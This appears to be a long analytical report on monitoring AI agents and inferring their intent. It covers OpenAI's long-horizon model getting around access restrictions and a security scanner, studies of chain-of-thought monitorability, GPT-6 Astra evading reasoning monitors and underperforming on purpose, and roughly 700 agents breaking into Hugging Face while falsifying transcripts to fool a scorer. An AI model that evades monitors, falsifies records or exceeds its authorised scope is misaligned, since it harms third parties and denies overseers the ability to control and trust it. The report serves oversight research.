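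Zenity recommends that companies list all their agents and write one sentence about the purpose of each. This takes little work and is useful, particularly for agents that run on a schedule and have no new request for a monitor to read. But a purpose such as "process refund requests" also fits an agent that pays a fraudulent refund. Companies would need to add limits, such as the largest refund the agent may pay without approval.

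Zenity, like Securonix, cites a favourable Gartner report but gives no error rates. Its post is more open than most about false alarms. Zenity says the hard part of detecting drift is deciding which departures from a request are meaningful, and that it is still difficult to monitor every agent in a large company without overwhelming analysts. It also advises buyers to ask vendors where their training labels come from and how they handle false positives when they block actions. It would also help buyers to ask for the false-positive rate per completed task, since even a small rate per action can mean that a large share of long tasks are stopped.

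## Judging a whole course of action: OpenAI's long-running model

An agent that works for days has many more opportunities to do harm than one that summarises twelve emails. In 2026 OpenAI tried out a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model could solve hard research problems and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that, during limited use inside the company, the model also did things nobody wanted, which earlier tests had not revealed.

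### Two incidents inside OpenAI

One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions tell participants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way around restrictions meant to block its access to outside systems, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

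The organisers' instructions had an effect similar to prompt injection, but there was no attacker, and the organisers wrote them for ordinary participants. The goal that best explains the model's actions is to finish the contest as its rules describe. Negligent employees also have ordinary goals, but few of them spend an hour breaking through a security barrier.

In the other incident, the model had a problem to solve and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to recover them from the system that evaluates submissions. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it got around the scanner through steps that each looked acceptable on its own. The model said in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was avoiding the scanner.

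### Why checking single actions failed

Many safety controls for AI systems examine one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones. OpenAI concluded that such checks cannot track the intent behind a long series of actions, and that a monitor must also assess "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

The scanner incident supports this conclusion well. If the model's only goal had been to solve the problem, it could have accepted the block and worked on its own solution, or asked the user for access. Instead, it looked for another way to reach the other systems' solutions, as expected if its effective goal was to get them. This evidence depends on the order of events, so a check that examines one action at a time would miss it because the check has no record of the earlier block.

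The public posting is weaker support for judging the whole trajectory. The user had asked for results to go only to Slack, so a monitor like AlignmentCheck could have flagged that single action. Reading the whole trajectory would mainly have given an earlier warning, during the hour the model spent looking for a way out.

Persistence makes both kinds of failure more likely. If each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through.

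During a long session, an agent may also break a rule unintentionally because it has lost track of it. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as they worked. The trajectory can help to distinguish forgetting from defiance. For example, forgetting is less likely if the agent mentioned the rule a minute before breaking it.

Checks on single steps are still useful. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends them for limits that must always hold, such as never sending out secrets. An agent can publish a password in one step, so a monitor that first infers the agent's overall purpose may respond too late.

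### Pausing the session and asking the user

OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false.

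To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations from internal use in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI does not report the number of situations or the recall. The replays did not reproduce the original situations exactly, and the model did not always attempt the same thing again because its behaviour varies from run to run.

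OpenAI gives three examples of low-severity misses:

- The model started a second coding agent with fewer safety restrictions than the task required.
- After noticing that a machine had disappeared, it explored others belonging to its user without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees.
- When its commands stopped responding, it issued one that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran.

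None of these actions did much damage, but damage is a poor measure of intent. The shutdown command, for example, was harmless only because it timed out. If an employee had tried to get into colleagues' machines without an apparent reason, a security team would want to know why, even if the attempts had failed.

The replay also cannot show how often the monitor interrupts legitimate work, because OpenAI chose situations in which the model had already misbehaved. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has been adjusting the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it does not say how many there were. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, though the extra training may have contributed as much to that as the monitor.

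A later test suggests how rare the serious cases are. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra produce the next turn of each in a simulation. The monitor flagged 34 of them for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. If all 34 flags were correct and there were no other cases, a monitor that caught every one but had a false-positive rate of 1% would also stop about 540 harmless tasks. Its precision would be about 6%.

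Letting the user decide makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the work can continue after a short delay. But the user wants the task finished and may approve whatever the agent was doing, particularly if the last ten alarms were false. The user is also a poor judge when the agent is helping with something the employer has forbidden. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which presents a similar monitor, warns that people may rely too much on automated alarms and recommends treating an alarm as an aid to a decision, not as proof of malice.

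OpenAI has since extended this kind of monitoring to customers who use Astra. The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't delay each action, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It can pause or end a conversation, and in some products the user can review an explanation and resume. For some API requests, no lasting identifier links one request to the next, so the monitor can't assemble the trajectory or pause it automatically.

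The monitor also raises a privacy concern, because it reads what people write to the agent as well as what the agent does. OpenAI says it honors its agreements with some customers not to retain their data, and so can't always explain why it stopped a conversation. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, so an employer may also learn from an alert about an agent what the employee using it was working on.

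### Reasoning as evidence of a goal

In the scanner incident, the model wrote down what it was trying to do. A monitor that reads this text, the chain of thought, doesn't have to work out the goal from actions alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes this kind of monitoring as a new but imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity for safety.

Much of the early evidence comes from a March 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who compared monitors that saw only an agent's actions with monitors that also saw its reasoning. The monitors that saw the reasoning had higher recall. Models sometimes wrote openly that they planned to exploit the way a task was scored, and such a plan is much easier to recognise than the exploit in the finished code.

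The same paper showed how training can destroy this evidence. If developers punish a model for writing that it will cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) also cites the paper for the finding that training can encourage models to obscure their reasoning. Training a model until its monitor stops raising alarms is therefore risky, because a lack of alarms could mean that the model behaves well or that it has stopped writing down its plans.

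Baker and colleagues also argued for asking whether a monitor can use a model's chain of thought to detect misbehaviour, a property called monitorability. Researchers had mostly asked whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning whether it reflects the process that produced the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret the computation inside a model. Monitorability is easier to test because it doesn't require interpreting that computation.

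The main argument for trusting a model's written reasoning is that models need it for hard problems. A model can do an easy task without writing anything, so the reasoning it writes may be a justification added afterwards. When a task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to write down at least some of the steps it uses.

Emmons and colleagues examined five models' reasoning on difficult questions that the models had answered correctly. Another language model graded whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. Average scores ranged from 95% to nearly 100%. But these models had no reason to hide anything, and the researchers say their method does not replace tests in which a model tries to evade a monitor.

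### Measuring what a monitor can learn

Guan and colleagues published a broader set of tests in December 2025, which OpenAI later used on Astra. In each test, an agent does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the agent did. There are three types:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change something, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor must detect whether the change influenced the answer.
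- **Process:** a problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the agent took.
- **Outcome:** the researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated, and the monitor must predict it.

The score combines recall with the false-positive rate. It is the square of their geometric mean, after converting the false-positive rate into the share of harmless cases the monitor correctly leaves alone:

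score = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, unlike under F1.

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning generally gives monitors more information, and that monitors with access to reasoning do much better than those with access only to actions. These findings support the earlier result from Baker and colleagues and cover a wider range of tasks.

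In tests that give a model a hint, the model may reach the right answer without using it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) therefore estimates what share of the successes the hint caused. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time without the hint and 80% with it, the hint accounts for at least half of the successes in the runs that included it. A monitor should find signs of the hint in at least half of those successes. If it finds signs in only 30% of them, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

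Models' written reasoning often fails this kind of test. In an April 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Exame also reports a reply by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful under other measures.

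### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argued that a model that cannot follow instructions about how to write its reasoning probably cannot disguise that reasoning either. One test asked models to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

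Six months later, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.3%, because longer reasoning is harder to control.

Van Deventer and colleagues give a reason for caution about such scores. Across twelve models, those better at adding text to their reasoning or changing its style tended to be easier to monitor. Only the ability to leave information out was sometimes associated with being harder to monitor. But Astra improved on all eight kinds of instruction in OpenAI's test, including some that require leaving words out.

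Astra also relies less on written reasoning than Sol does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on competition mathematics without allowing any written reasoning. Astra could solve half of the problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve half of those that take a person 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

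In the tests by Guan and colleagues, a monitor that read only reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but some differences remained. A monitor that read everything also did worse with Astra, while one that read only actions did better. That improvement is only partly reassuring, because in one test both models smuggled out the same confidential figures and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them more clumsily.

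OpenAI then tested Astra under conditions meant to make it evade monitors. In most of these tests, researchers told the model to misbehave, so the results show what it can do, not how often it would misbehave without being told to.

| Task given to Astra | Monitor that reads only reasoning | Monitor that also reads actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy system, without being told of a monitor | Caught every successful attack | Caught every successful attack |
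| Attack the decoy after learning that a monitor reads its reasoning | Missed many more attacks | Caught every successful attack |
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems while doing ordinary coding | Astra often evaded it | A sensitive monitor caught nearly all |
| Deliberately fail a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it | Recall below 11% | Recall close to zero |

For the decoy system, OpenAI did not have to tell Astra to evade the monitor. After Astra learned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none.

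The last row is the most worrying for intent inference. A monitor can recognise an attack from its actions, but a wrong answer looks the same whether the model made a mistake or failed on purpose. The answer's likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and only the model's reasoning could reveal the difference. The monitor that also read actions was the first layer of OpenAI's general system and wasn't built specifically for this task. Even so, OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed.

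The sabotage result also depends on what a company does with an alarm. OpenAI's working system gives each alarm a priority, and only the highest-priority alarms alert the security team immediately. Astra sometimes avoided triggering one of these. In one case, it described a forbidden change as a permitted test, and a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions allowed the change.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning in ordinary-looking text. When researchers gave it a secret mathematics problem that it could only solve by writing out the steps, a monitor always noticed. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning.

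*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, objects that reasoning can help with a harmful plan without revealing it. A revolutionary can still use a notebook to keep track of train times even if the secret police will read it. This is a good objection because many steps in a data theft, such as finding a file and checking its size, require only the notes that ordinary work would. A monitor that also had access to the actions could still detect where the file went.

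### When reading the reasoning makes detection worse

In an AISI simulation that Exame reported in November 2026, a monitor missed more violations when it read the full reasoning as well as the actions. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, examined records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them with only the actions and 51% with the full reasoning added. This contrasts with the results up to this point, which might suggest that a monitor should always read both.

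OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or say how many records the comparison used, so 51% may not hold elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that the monitor accepted Astra's own account of what it was doing. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

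A company could avoid some of this risk by running two monitors separately, one on the actions and one on the reasoning, and raising an alarm if either flags a problem. On the same records, the pair would miss at most the 19% that the action monitor missed on its own. It would raise at least as many false alarms as the action monitor, and probably more.

### Why monitorability fell, and whether training can restore it

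OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did not significantly train Astra on the content of its reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the increase in control. It found that control rose along with the ability to solve problems without writing, and is still investigating the cause.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large to come from greater capability alone. It cites OpenAI's March study, in which training by reinforcement (rewarding a model for good results) reduced control over reasoning, whereas Astra's control grew during such training. It also suggests that Astra's looped architecture may contribute. This design passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing each token, so the model can do more computation without writing it out. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts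 were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

Wang and colleagues tested small looped models and found no evidence that they were systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. More loops did reduce monitorability on some tasks when researchers told the model to conceal a hint. With one model, going from four loops to eight lowered the score on logic problems from 77.9% to 41.8%. These models have only 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to Astra. They suggest that looping does not by itself make a model harder to monitor, but that the number of loops may matter.

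By November, OpenAI expected the problem to get worse. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some architectural changes make a model better at reasoning without writing its reasoning down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. The paper calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's next model was even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, though monitors that also had access to its actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

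*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) offers some hope that developers can reverse the decline. The method rewards a model when its reasoning helps to predict its output. It doesn't use a monitor, so it should avoid teaching the model to fool one. The researchers deliberately made three models' reasoning less informative, and the method then improved monitorability in all three. It is unknown whether the method would work on a model as capable as Astra, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer short reasoning, which costs less to produce.

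### Reasoning as one layer among several

OpenAI's response to these problems is that it does not rely on the model's reasoning alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and accepts that checks beyond the model's chain of thought are needed. When Astra came out, Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, said that the monitors in use also have access to the model's actions and still work reliably.

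The evidence for the action layer is fairly good where the harm is visible. Monitors with access to actions caught every attack on the decoy system, and OpenAI considers many highly destructive actions incriminating enough even without the model's reasoning. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its training and testing environments, which protects against harmful actions regardless of the model's intent.

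Another layer of monitoring examines the numerical activity inside the model while it works. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites recent studies in which this activity revealed more than the corresponding text. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes two selected cases in which a detector of this kind flagged harmful trajectories that two text-based filters had passed. In one, an agent responds to a patient's headaches and muscle twitching by changing the settings of a stimulation device, and only then tells the patient. Two selected cases are too few to estimate the detector's error rate. OpenAI already uses internal activity to detect dangerous biological and cyber content in some higher-risk settings, but is still investigating it as an alternative to reading the model's reasoning for signs of misalignment. Each new model needs its own detector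 because the patterns of activity differ between models.

Several layers help most when they fail in different cases. For example, an action monitor might miss 20% of harmful sessions and an internal-state monitor 30%. If their errors are independent, only 6% of harmful sessions get past both. If the internal-state monitor also misses every session that the action monitor misses, the pair still misses 20%. Nobody has published a comparison of which sessions each layer misses for Astra.

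OpenAI's main layer of protection is the model's own good behaviour, and the evidence for that also depends partly on the monitors. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. Astra may behave better, or its misbehaviour may be harder to detect. The improvement is probably real for serious acts such as deleting data or switching off a monitor, because these are visible in the model's actions. It also remained when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model wrote that it might be in a test. The lower count is weak evidence that Astra doesn't deliberately underperform, because the same kind of monitor almost never caught deliberate underperformance.

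## Establishing agents' motives after an attack: the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking tests in July 2026. OpenAI had not applied its chain-of-thought monitors to those tests, so the agents' reasoning was not being monitored during the attack. Investigators had to work out the agents' motives afterwards, using records that some of the agents had partly falsified.

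### From an impossible test to an attack

The test was ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw can't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this affects 30 to 40% of the programs.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in a software service the agents all used, and others replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private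 data. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full chain of thought.

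OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but they turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. This selection could also distort conclusions about motive, because it favours agents that attacked over agents that read the board but did not attack. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

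To check how complete the collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a likely author for another six. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages, although gaps in the transcripts meant they could see only a little over 90% of the activity.

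Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model searched the transcripts twelve times, each time for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and rated each example from 1 to 5 for importance. Other copies of the model then studied the top-rated examples and a random selection of the rest. The investigators read selected passages themselves but had to rely on the model for much of the analysis.

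### Stealing answers or understanding the scorer

The agents may have attacked either to steal answers to their tasks or to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators had the model label every reason for joining that appeared in the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
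|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have been labelled with both of the top two reasons, so these labels barely help to choose between the explanations. The model also picked a main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

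Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs, or even the scorer's code, that would help them make a calculated flag look honestly earned.

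| Evidence | If they mainly wanted answers | If they mainly wanted to understand the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| They downloaded private test data | Expected | Expected |
| They could already calculate the flags | They had little reason to attack | They still had a reason to attack |
| Most earlier work on the board was about faking results or tampering with scoring | Surprising | Expected |
| Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn how the scorer worked | Surprising | Expected |

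The downloads have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the case for the scorer depends on the other three rows. The flags are weaker evidence than they seem, because "answers" can also mean worked solutions, and an agent that had its flag but feared the scorer might still want to copy a solution that used the intended flaw. An impossible task has no such solution. Many agents were confident that their task was impossible, but others may have been unsure.

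Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to separate, and that agents may have wanted other agents' records for either purpose. The researchers also had no time to check the labels carefully. If the labeling model had misjudged the main motive of 15 of the 100 agents in the same direction, the two explanations would be tied at 45% each. The 100 agents also don't provide independent evidence, because nearly all of them were probably copies of one model reading the same messages. The explanation based on the scorer is still better, because it accounts for both the days of work before the attack and what the agents wrote when they joined.

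The agents were wrong about the scorer, however. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they had calculated. An investigator who knew this, but not what the agents believed, would have seen no reason for them to study the scorer and might have looked for a more sinister motive. To predict an agent's actions from its goal, investigators also need to know its beliefs. Here they could learn of the false belief from the agents' messages and reasoning, but not from their actions alone.

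### Knowing that the attack was out of scope

The agents' instructions clearly limited them to the intended flaw. In a smaller check of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often recognised that they or others were doing something unintended. They found none that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but gave reasons to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

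Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% joined the attack. Many had no clear idea how it would help them, but hoped to find something useful and share it. They also treated messages from other agents as authoritative. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems could do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training to work with other agents might explain such behaviour, but the investigators did not have the scope to test this.

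At least one agent noticed that another had uploaded malicious datasets, called this malicious activity and declined to take part. OpenAI quotes others that stayed out, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Neither account gives the total number that refused.

Some agents joined the intrusion but kept to certain limits. One kept using stolen credentials but decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. Another wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access and asked the board for consent, but a different agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person. This suggests that the agents could still recognise and respect a boundary, even while taking part in a break-in. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered warning a human, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting the intrusion was not their task, and others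 saw no easy way to report it.

This makes the agents hard to classify as insiders. They knowingly broke the rules, as malicious employees do, but their reasoning gives little sign that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

### Whether 700 agents shared an intent

Several hundred agents can pursue the same goal with similar intentions but no joint plan, just as a thousand students can each decide independently to cheat in the same exam. Similar intentions are even weaker evidence of a plan among agents, because copies of one model are likely to react to the same problem in the same way.

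But the agents on the board also coordinated. They divided up the work, assigned tasks and agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing an action. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

The experiments on the scorer are the best evidence of a common purpose. To find out how the scorer worked, some agents set up programs to send information to the board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. These agents could not benefit from the results, and a mistake could have made them fail. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have taken that risk.

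However, many of the volunteers thought they had already lost, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them for having the calculated flag in their transcripts. Others were about to run out of computing budget. One agent with plenty of budget left agreed to end its run after others pressed it to, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". It did make a sacrifice, but it probably thought it was giving up little.

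Coordination also broke down. Some agents ignored requests to pause, and others overwrote one another's work. One proposed a risky step and gave the rest about 40 seconds to object. The agents had different reasons for attacking Hugging Face. The agent that sent so many assignments hoped to use the company's servers to replace the programs the agents had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when the others found no connection.

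Many of the agents therefore seem to have shared an intent to trick the scorer, since they adjusted their plans to one another and gave things up for that goal. It would be wrong to attribute that intent to every agent on the board, or to treat the attack as the plan of a single mind. An investigator who inferred motive from membership alone would have counted the agent that refused among the attackers, because it had read the same board as the others.

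### Falsified actions and unaltered reasoning

Because agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, they looked for ways to falsify them. They developed a method for appearing to run one command while running another, and shared it on the board. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified records. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then wait, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and the command ends immediately.

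All the falsifications the investigators found were obvious small tests like this one, and they saw no agent use the method to hide part of the attack. But a more convincing falsification would be harder to find, and the search that counted the 96 cases missed some known ones, including one by the agent that had started the board. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries from their transcripts, apparently without success.

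OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. However, Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but OpenAI's report doesn't explain the difference.

The agents showed little interest in changing their reasoning, though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" A separate search for agents planning to disguise their reasoning found none. The investigators suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought.

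Investigators usually rely on the record of what somebody did and doubt the person's explanation. Here the agents' reasoning deserved more trust than the record of their actions, because they had a motive to falsify their actions and apparently none to falsify their reasoning. Agents may not remain this open, since GPT-6 Astra wrote less reasoning in OpenAI's later tests once it knew that a monitor was reading it.

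Whom the agents tried to deceive is also evidence of their motive. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that planned to alter their transcripts always wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive humans, such as a malicious code change with an innocent-sounding description. This supports the explanation that the agents wanted to pass the test.

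An investigator can partly check a doubtful transcript against records that the agent did not control, such as the messages other agents received and Hugging Face's server logs. Wijk and colleagues traced messages between agents in this way, but they relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for the technical details of the attack.

### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators' main worry about their method was its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, its description of the malicious code change did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. Copies of the model had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

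Some of the searches were unreliable. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The investigators' first search for interest in falsifying transcripts used looser criteria and flagged about 50% of agents. The final, stricter search gave a figure of at least 20%, which they think is an underestimate.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. METR and Redwood took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that they did not want to discourage other companies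 from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July and left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigators also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They therefore couldn't use the most direct test of motive, which was to tell copies of the model that the scorer checks only the flag and see whether the copies still attacked. If the agents had wanted only to get past the scorer, most copies should have submitted their flags and stopped.

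The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a full inquiry needs, including permission to run the models involved and to search their training data. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months.

### OpenAI's account and the view from Hugging Face

OpenAI put more weight on stealing answers as a motive. Its technical report says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and its summary calls this a primary driver of the incident. But the summary also says that most agents already had the correct flag, and that they often kept working on the attack days after finding it because they were worried about the scorer.

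In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and the accounts may differ partly because they describe different times. On 9 July, before anyone had broken into Hugging Face, one agent searched another company's test system, hoping that an earlier agent had solved its task. The investigators' figures describe agents that joined the board two days later, when agents there had been working on the scorer for some time.

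OpenAI could also examine the model's training, which the investigators could not. It found that agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around restrictions. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. This suggests that the unsolved tasks led to much of the behaviour, whatever the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face.

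Hugging Face had far less evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company could see the speed and number of actions, but eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* notes that it had not determined which language model was behind them. It also couldn't see that hundreds of agents were involved. Earlier accounts had put the number at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

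Hugging Face's later analysis found about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be cautiously exploring what it could do. The actions support the claim that it wasn't trying to break things, since an attacker trying to cause damage could have deleted data, but a careful spy would also avoid breaking things. OpenAI had publicly said that its models were trying to solve a test before Carreira spoke, so his view is not independent evidence of what outsiders could have inferred. The server records could show which files the agents took, but not whether they wanted the answers or clues about the scorer.

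### What the motive changed in the response

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, before it knew who was responsible or why. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and began stopping the tests before it had linked them to Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials and found that the company had already done so.

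Neither company needed to know the agents' motive to take these steps, and waiting to establish it would have made the damage worse. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the same defences whether the attacker is a person or a model, including limited permissions and credentials that expire quickly. The stolen data was also at risk even though the motive was harmless, because GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset, where strangers could have found it.

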